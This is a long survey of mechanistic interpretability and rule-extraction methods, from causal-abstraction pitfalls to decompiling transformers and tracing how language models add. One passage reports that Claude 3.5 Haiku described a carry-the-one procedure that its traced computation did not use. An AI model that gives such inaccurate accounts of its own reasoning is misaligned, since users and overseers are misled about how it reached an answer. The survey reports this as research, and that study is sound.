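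One could object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever our tests can show. The paper does not deny this, but notes that finding the true algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out.

### A direction that acts through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), showed that even a linear map can mislead, because swapping activations along a direction may change the output by switching on a route that the network was not using.

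Suppose part of a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. The network passes on the property by another route. Swapping either number alone changes nothing, since later layers ignore the first and the second is the same for all inputs. But if we swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the output can change exactly as if this direction normally carried the property.

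A search that rewards effects on the output may well pick the diagonal. In a 2024 reply, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and that they depend on the definition of causation. The example supports the second point. The diagonal is a cause of the output if a cause is anything that changes the output when altered, but not if a cause must be part of the route the network normally uses. The first definition may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. Explaining how the network reached its answer requires the second, so the researcher should also check that disabling the proposed route changes normal runs.

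### Allowing only simple maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the copying layer above, the obvious linear map for the wrong pairing swaps the difference x₁ − x₃. With the same base and source as before, this swap changes the layer's values to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Both of the network's own pairs now differ by 0.5, so the network outputs 1, but the wrong pairing predicts 0. Swapping x₁ − x₂ instead gives the output that the right pairing predicts in all 256 cases. A linear map can therefore distinguish the pairings where a flexible one could not. But it still makes a layer that only copies appear to compare its inputs, because the map itself does the subtraction.

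The restriction also fails if a network encodes information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in language models, numbers arranged in a helix, and recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. The circle is a weaker counterexample than the recurrent networks, because a rotation can pick out the plane that contains the circle, and one can then swap both of its coordinates together. The recurrent networks may have no such plane.

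When a linear map fails and a flexible one succeeds, as in the third layer of the object networks, the layer may hold the variable in a non-linear form that the linear map misses, or the flexible map may compute the variable from other information. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

A natural compromise is to allow flexible maps but penalise their complexity. This would probably favour the right pairing in the copying layer, where a simple subtraction is enough. Probe researchers tried several versions, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate never produced an accepted solution. Nothing determines how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer in the map. A complexity penalty also cannot help with nodes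 A and B, because the two single-node explanations are equally simple. Reporting the score for maps of every size, as Sutter and colleagues did for the 410-million-parameter model, avoids an arbitrary penalty but leaves readers to decide how complex a map to accept.

### Comparing with untrained networks

Another control is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. If B random networks have the same design as the trained one, then

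p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If every random network scores 100 percent, as with the flexible maps on the sentence task, the p-value is 1 and the trained network's perfect score is no evidence.

The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random versions of each model. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training has added.

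In the test where a probe predicted the locations of places on a map, the random versions of Pythia-160M had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. The trained layers raised this slightly, while the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end. The difference was clear by the last layers, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

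Untrained networks are therefore a good control for claims that a network has learned something, including claims about latent reasoning models. But this control cannot show which of several explanations is right for a trained network. If two incompatible algorithms both score 100 percent in the trained network and 60 percent in random networks, both pass. Random networks are also not a neutral baseline, since on the sentence task the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder to recover with the map.

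### Requiring predictions about new cases

The map in the proof is in effect a huge lookup table, so it may not work for inputs left out of it. The learned maps scored high on test cases not used in training. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the score on the sentence task was low. The maps had probably learned which activations make the network produce each particular name, not how the network handles the order of names in general.

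This looks like the most useful of the four remedies, because it detects memorisation without assuming anything about how the network encodes information. But it does not detect a map that computes by a general rule. The map for the wrong pairing follows such a rule, so someone who worked out the rule from 12 of the 16 inputs could correctly predict swaps involving the other four.

New kinds of input are more informative. On 1, 2, 1, 3, the numbers differ within both of the network's pairs, so it outputs 1. The wrong pairing predicts 0, because the first and third numbers are equal but the second and fourth are not. Testing a different layer also exposes the wrong pairing, which fails in the first hidden layer. An explanation that covers where a variable is and what later layers do with it can be tested in more of these ways than one that gives only a single location.

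### When two explanations count as one

If several explanations fit a network, some may differ only in wording. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they describe exactly the same networks.

Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test, called congruity, that compares two networks without specifying their explanations. The researcher makes variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the explanation the same. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. Activations are similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. Congruity is 1 if a network is closer to its own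 variant half the time, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first applied this to networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflects how different two solutions are.

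On a sentence task like the one above, Sun and Toneva compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This is expected, since earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. But models in one family also share a design and training data, which could itself make their activations similar. The list-checking networks are better evidence because those with the same solution differed in design. The test also depends on correctly identifying the components that do not matter, and its similarity measure is itself linear.

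The definition of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. If an explanation is the network's own circuit and only one map is allowed, that circuit is the explanation's only implementation, and nothing with different weights counts as equivalent. If an explanation does not specify any intermediate steps and every map is allowed, every circuit for the task implements it.

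The two pairings of the four-input circuit fall between these extremes. With unlimited maps and inputs of 0 and 1, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements both pairings, so the pairings count as one explanation among those networks. If each comparison must instead have its own neurons in the first hidden layer, the 13-number network implements only one pairing, so the pairings count as two explanations.

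## Rules and programs extracted from trained networks

Rule-extraction methods derive an explanation from a trained network, usually as if-then rules, a decision tree or a program. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) distinguishes decompositional methods, which use the network's parameters, from pedagogical methods, which use its behaviour. Some methods combine the two. Early researchers judged the extracted explanations largely by fidelity.

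### Reading a rule off one unit

Decompositional methods treat each unit of a network as a small rule. Suppose a unit has a bias of −5 and five binary inputs (0 or 1), each with a weight of 2. Its output is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, or 2k − 5 when k inputs are active.

| Active inputs | z | Unit's output | "At least 3 of 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
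| 0 | −5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |

If we count an output above 0.5 as active, the rule "at least 3 of 5 inputs are active" is right in every row. A rule that counts how many of N conditions hold is called an M-of-N rule. Without counting, we would need 10 if-then rules, one for each set of three inputs. Replacing "at least 10 of 20" would take 184,756 rules.

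The rule leaves out the margin, which is how far the output is from the threshold. Suppose the next unit multiplies this output by a weight of 4 and adds a bias of −3.5. With five active inputs to the first unit, the result is 0.47 and the next unit is active, but with three it is −0.58 and the next unit is inactive. Because the rule treats the output as 1 in both cases, it wrongly predicts that the next unit is active in the second case, even though it correctly places the first unit's output above the threshold.

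It also leaves out how inputs trade off against each other. Inputs that come from other units need not be exactly 0 or 1. Two inputs at 1 and three at 0.2 give z = 0.2 and an output of 0.55, so the three weak inputs make up for a missing strong one. Someone who counts only inputs above 0.5 finds two and concludes that the unit is inactive.

Adding the inputs up properly would fix this, but the rule would still differ from the unit near the threshold. The unit's output rises smoothly from 0.495 to 0.505 as the sum of the inputs goes from 2.49 to 2.51, whereas any yes-or-no rule jumps from 0 to 1.

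### M-of-N rules for DNA

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted M-of-N rules from networks that classify stretches of DNA. One task was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik translated rules from the biological literature into a network and then trained it on examples. Many units therefore started with a known meaning. The method assumes that training does not change these meanings much and that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1.

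Earlier methods searched for all sets of links that could activate a unit. The number of sets doubles with every additional link, so in practice the search has to stop early. Even so, Towell and Shavlik's version of it returned 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter network. Their own method first simplifies the network:

1. Group links with similar weights, and give every link in a group the group's average weight.
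2. Remove groups that do not affect whether the unit is active.
3. Retrain the biases, with a steeper sigmoid.
4. Write each unit as a rule about how many links in each group are active.

In one of their examples, a unit has four links with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong links add up to 12.2. The weak links can never change the result, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong links".

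The steeper sigmoid multiplies z by 5 or more. In the five-input unit, a factor of 5 would change the outputs for two and three active inputs from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.007 and 0.993. The rule would then fit almost perfectly, but only because the unit has changed. Towell and Shavlik write that the extracted rules exactly re-express the network, but this is true only of the simplified network, not the one they started with.

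The table shows how often the rules agreed with the original network on its training examples.

| Task and method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, sets of links | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, sets of links | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The overall figures are high partly because the networks made few mistakes on examples they had trained on. When the promoter network made a mistake, the M-of-N rules reproduced it only 10 percent of the time. The task has only two possible answers, so the rules gave the correct one in the other 90 percent of cases. Someone who consulted the rules to learn why the network had misclassified a sequence would usually find an argument for the correct classification.

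This is a defect only if the rules are meant to explain the network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* distinguishes that goal from using a network to obtain accurate rules that will replace it. The second goal requires only accuracy, and several researchers found that extracted rules did better than the original network on new cases. Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules also had a slightly lower error rate on new examples than their networks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

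### Decision trees from questions

Craven and Shavlik used the pedagogical approach in their mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, ignores the network's weights and builds a decision tree from the network's classifications of examples. Each branching point is an M-of-N test. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data at the lower branches because few training examples reach them. TREPAN can generate more examples that would reach a given branch and use the network to classify them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

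To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN estimates how much fidelity there is to gain:

priority = share of examples that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those examples)

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and measured fidelity on examples not used for training. They did not report the last column below, but it can be calculated from their results if each task has two classes. In that case, the tree and the network disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases that both get wrong is half of (network errors + tree errors − disagreements).

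| Task | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Network errors the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 90% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 83% |

The heart-disease tree seems to have captured much of what was peculiar to its network, including most of its mistakes. The promoter tree agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than with the network it is supposed to describe. The trees' fidelity figures of 94 and 86 percent look similar, but the trees differ greatly in the share of their networks' errors that they repeat.

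TREPAN makes up examples for the network to classify, choosing each feature's value separately according to how common it is in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, so some of the examples are probably cases that would hardly ever occur. More importantly, the tree at best accurately describes the function the network computes, not the steps the network takes to compute it. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN would work equally well on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which just compares a new case with stored ones.

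### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a state vector after each symbol it reads, whereas a finite automaton moves between a limited number of states and accepts or rejects a sequence based on its final state. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

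L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular sequence should be accepted, which can be answered by having the network classify it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which sequence it fails. Weiss and colleagues approximated the second answer because there are infinitely many sequences to check. They divided the space of state vectors into regions, treated these regions as the states of a second automaton, and searched for sequences on which the two automata disagreed. They ran each such sequence through the network. If the network's classification differed from the proposed automaton's, the sequence was a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and they split one of them.

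For seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. For networks trained on random 10-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9 percent of sequences of length 1,000.

Balanced parentheses were harder, because no finite automaton can represent unlimited nesting. L* added one level of nesting with each counterexample and reached a depth of eight within 400 seconds. The resulting automata agreed with two networks on 99.98 percent of their training sequences. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, L* reached a depth of only two or three. Agreement was still 87 percent for one network and 94 percent for the other, so an automaton can agree with a network on most sequences and still miss most of the structure.

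The method failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* eventually produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. They also stress that failing to find more disagreements does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

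If the network and the automaton were equivalent, and the automaton had no superfluous states, we could say more about the network's steps than we could for the four-input circuit, where perfect agreement on outputs left two possible pairings. A recurrent network has access to earlier symbols only through its state vector. If two beginnings of a sequence led to the same vector, the network would treat any continuation the same way after both, so the automaton would have to be in the same state after both. Each state vector that the network can reach therefore belongs to exactly one state of the automaton, and swapping whole vectors between runs would always have the predicted effect. This still would not explain how the network computes one vector from the previous one, and the set of vectors for one state might have a very complicated shape.

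An older method, which sets no limit on the size of the description, divides every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals. This gives at least 2⁵⁰ cells for the smallest networks that Weiss and colleagues tested. The automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. On the sequences they covered, they often agreed with the network more than 99 percent of the time. Weiss and colleagues note that this may be because nearly every vector was in its own cell. In that case, the automaton would be little more than a record of what the network did, like the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

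### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In a transformer, attention gives each position access to all earlier ones, so there is no single state for an automaton to follow. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called D-RASP and a method for translating trained transformers into it.

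A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number. It can score pairs of positions, use the scores to average a variable over earlier positions, transform a variable at each position separately, and turn variables into scores for the next token.

The first part of the translation is exact. In these transformers, the running vector starts as the sum of a token vector t and a position vector p. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors through a matrix A, and one can multiply this out like (a + b)(c + d):

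(t + p)·A(t′ + p′) = t·At′ + t·Ap′ + p·At′ + p·Ap′

Each term becomes a line of the program, with one line comparing tokens with tokens, another comparing tokens with positions, and so on. Repeating this through all the layers gives every route by which information can travel its own variables. Huang and colleagues prove that the program has the same outputs as the transformer. They also prove that the running vector at every layer is a weighted sum of the program's variables, so the program captures the intermediate states exactly too.

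The proof requires layer normalisation, the step that rescales the running vector, to be linear, but normally this step divides a vector by its own spread, which is not linear. The MLPs also remain in the program as unexplained functions. The program can also be enormous. For transformers that find the most frequent character in a string, the translation of a one-layer model has 56 lines and that of a four-layer model has 16,201,616.

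Everything that makes the program readable comes afterwards, and these steps are lossy.

| Step | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Linearise | Layer normalisation rescales by fixed amounts, which Huang and colleagues fit to the model. |
| Prune | Inputs with little effect on the output become zero or a constant. |
| Split | Where possible, an MLP that reads several variables becomes a sum of newly fitted functions that each read one. |
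| Substitute | Functions and matrices become standard operations such as "same token" or "previous position", where this works. |
| Round | The remaining matrices keep few entries, and these become whole numbers. |

Huang and colleagues check each program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. They choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90 percent, so the program they report may disagree with the model on up to one input in ten.

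Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens in the string and use the result as scores. Without special tokens, the string "aba" gives 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b", so the answer is "a".

Another short program describes a model that tracks parentheses nested up to four deep. The program computes the fractions of the sequence so far that are opening parentheses, closing parentheses and start markers. An opening parenthesis may come next if the opening fraction minus the closing fraction is less than four times the start-marker fraction. After the start marker and "(()", the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so another opening parenthesis is allowed because 1/4 is less than 1. Since there is only one start marker, this is the same as checking that fewer than four parentheses are open. However, this inequality is not written in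 the program. The comparison happens in a function for which the library had no substitute, and Huang and colleagues interpreted that function from its responses to sample inputs. After 150 symbols, one parenthesis more or less changes the fractions by only about 0.007, so the interpretation depends on how the function behaves very close to its threshold.

### When decompilation worked

The models were small transformers, each trained on one task with inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the model that performed best on longer inputs.

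| | Tasks | Models that coped with longer inputs | Of these, turned into short programs | Other models turned into short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested parentheses | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues think this supports the idea that transformers handle longer inputs when they have learned a short RASP program. They regard the method's failures on the other models as a finding about those models. This is plausible for repeated copying, parity and binary addition, where even the best models did badly on long inputs. It does not explain the method's failure on five formal languages where the models handled long inputs well. One of these was nesting up to depth three, although the method worked for depths two, four and twelve. The depth-three model stopped working when its layer normalisation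 was made linear, so the failure was probably due to that particular model or the method rather than the task.

The pattern was also less consistent when they trained ten models per task, varying only the random seed. On one task, none of the ten models handled longer inputs, but the method still worked for two of them. On another, all ten handled longer inputs, but the method worked for only seven.

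Match accuracy alone is weak evidence about the steps a model follows, because the outputs of a model that solves a task almost perfectly will closely match those of any correct program for that task. Pruning provides better evidence because it removes parts of the model and shows that the rest is enough. But, as with nodes A and B, one part can be enough even when others also contribute. The method also does not always return the textbook solution, which counts in its favour. For nesting depths two and twelve, the programs give opening and closing parentheses unequal weights, which complicates the algorithm and presumably reflects something about those two models. Interchange interventions on the programs' variables would test the steps more directly.

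### Whether a rule with exceptions can be true

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to surrogates in general. She argued that an explanation that agreed with a model completely would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is unfaithful wherever it disagrees with the model. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, a person who has been refused a loan cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10 percent.

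D-RASP illustrates both sides of this dilemma, with an exact program of 16 million lines and a three-line program that has to match the model on only 90 percent of inputs. But the first half of the argument is too strong, because an explanation can be shorter than a model and agree with it everywhere in a given range, as the four-input circuit and the 13-number network show.

Stating the error as part of the explanation also answers the second half. "The unit is active if at least 3 of 5 inputs are active" is wrong about the exact output in every row of the first table, whereas "On inputs of 0 and 1, the output is at least 0.73 if three or more inputs are active, and at most 0.27 otherwise" has no exceptions. This second statement does not determine what the next unit does, since 4 × 0.73 − 3.5 is negative and 4 × 0.99 − 3.5 is positive, but it makes no false prediction.

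A fidelity of 93 percent is an average over a set of examples, not a bound of this kind, and it does not show where the other 7 percent are. Towell and Shavlik doubted that anyone could do much better. They wrote that there is no way to limit how the rules will differ from a network of reasonable complexity, short of copying a unit and its links exactly, because many weak links that the rules ignore can add up. The reply to Rudin is therefore right in principle, but the classical methods did not supply the bounds it depends on.

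It is often easier to state the range of inputs over which an extracted program matches its model. Six of Huang and colleagues' models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on long ones. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, the method worked for three of the six. These programs could accurately describe the models over that range, but they do not match the models on longer inputs, so they cannot explain why the models fail there.

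Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand in the first place. Craven and Shavlik's results suggest that this reduces accuracy, but by less if the model is extracted from a network. Trees that an ordinary program built directly from the data were 3.0 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, while the extracted trees were 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate. Faithfulness doesn't matter if someone uses the extracted tree in place of the network, but if the network still makes the decisions, Rudin's objection applies to every case on which the two disagree.

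### Rules for language models

Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to large language models. They think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole large language model, because the training data is so varied, but that parts of one might implement short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses induction, a mechanism that Redwood Research studied in a two-layer model and that other researchers have found in real language models.

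Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, make interventions part of rule extraction. For arithmetic problems, a second language model suggests conditions that might matter, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A rule-extraction program uses these conditions to separate the problems that the model under study gets right from those it gets wrong. The researchers then look for individual numbers in the MLPs' outputs whose replacement with a typical value changes whether the answer is correct. They test groups of numbers first, which saves most of the work. For each number they find, they extract a rule that predicts on which problems the replacement will matter.

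Across all their tasks, including non-arithmetic ones, they found 1,749 such numbers in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Of these, 399 (less than a quarter) had extracted rules that predicted new cases well, with a correlation of at least 0.70 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The replacements affected at least 97.6 percent of the arithmetic answers that had been correct, but this is weak evidence because changing enough of a model easily breaks it. They also corrected up to 72.8 percent of the model's wrong answers, which is harder to explain as damage.

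These numbers are single coordinates of what an MLP adds to the running vector. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that such coordinates are individually meaningful, which may explain why so many lacked a good rule. The method could also be applied to other directions, which might have better rules. Even a successful rule, such as "the result is between 175 and 200", predicts only on which problems the answer depends on the coordinate, not what the coordinate contributes to the sum.

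## How a language model adds, described as steps, heuristics, geometry and feature graphs

Several groups have tried to explain how language models add, often using different formats for the same models. Addition is a good case for comparing these explanations because researchers can test a model on every pair of two-digit numbers and know the right answer each time.

### Two descriptions of 36 + 59

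Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced what led to the answer and found two paths running in parallel instead.

| Path | An early feature | How the numbers combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
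| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number that fits both results is 95.

The model's explanation is partly right about one step, since the model does combine a final 6 with a final 9. But the trace has no step for carrying a 1. The approximate path makes carrying unnecessary because it estimates the size of the whole sum instead of adding the digits 3 and 5.

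Unlike a chain of thought, this explanation came after the answer, so the model could not have used it to add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add without such a guide. All this assumes that the trace is right, which depends on how the researchers made it.

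### How to make an attribution graph

The trace is an attribution graph, the same kind of diagram as the one for the Dallas prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a surrogate for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running vector at one layer, becomes active if a weighted sum passes a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the surrogate for reproducing the MLP outputs with few active features.
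2. Run the original model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an error term that makes up the difference.
3. Compute the links. A link's strength is the source feature's activity times the weight connecting it to the target, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links.
4. Remove nodes and links that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
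5. Intervene on these groups in the original model, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

With the error terms, the surrogate exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Without the error terms, the largest surrogate for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

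The design of the features also affects the graph's structure. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues use this to explain why the graph has intermediate "lookup" features like "6 plus 9", which later features combine into "ends in 5".

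In some models, such as those in the Llama family, the MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums, so the constraint does not hold. For example, if s is the sum of the two numbers being added, (s − 4.5) × (5.5 − s) is positive when s is 5 and negative for every other whole number. A transcoder trained on such a model could therefore show a lookup step that the model itself does not need.

### Testing the two paths

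Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36 + 59 by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. With the final 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these numbers.

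Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic. It was active just before the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This swap is more convincing than the suppression because it produced a specific new answer that they could predict.

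### What the graphs miss

The method gave insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and Anthropic reports that even short prompts take a few hours of human work. The largest surrogate for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. On one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

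Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, and answered B, for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that information acted through attention. Likewise, the graph for 36 + 59 does not explain why attention brought both numbers to the last position. The interventions also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal what was missing.

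More worryingly, the surrogate may reach the same activations by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this. The study also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models. A graph of addition could therefore make successive steps look more parallel than they are.

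Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the surrogate and the original model responded similarly, but their responses differed considerably more in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

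### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explained arithmetic using a model's own neurons, without a surrogate model, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they kept only this circuit and set every other component to its average, it recovered 96 percent of the full model's performance, measured by the score for the right answer.

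About 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough. Many respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of the right answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many small contributions add up, so no single neuron has to identify the answer.

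Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a type of heuristic if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts that the type should cover. For each operator, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one type. That share depends on the number of types allowed, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose types people can recognise.

The interventions are better evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other prompts. Most answers were still correct, presumably because of the remaining heuristics.

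The account explains the model's mistakes less well. The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, the opposite of what would be expected if mistakes happened because too few heuristics applied. But those neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower. A list of heuristics without the strength of their contributions would therefore not show which sums the model gets wrong.

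### Adding angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers, using sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each T, the cosine and sine place the number on a circle, which it goes round once each time a increases by T. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

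On the ten-step circle, each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°, the position of 5. Numbers with the same last digit share a position, so the same calculation gives the last digit of 36 + 59.

On the hundred-step circle, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Their angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. This circle alone would be enough for sums below 100 if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. If the model can only place the angle between 317° and 349°, the sum could be anything from 88 to 97. The ten-step circle then leaves only 95, as the last-digit path does in Claude.

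A model can turn angles into an answer by scoring each candidate with the cosine of its angular distance from the sum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that with one circle, numbers next to the right answer also score highly, and that a small transformer trained on clock-like addition solves this problem by using several. The table applies this method to 36 + 59, giving each of the four circles equal weight.

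| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
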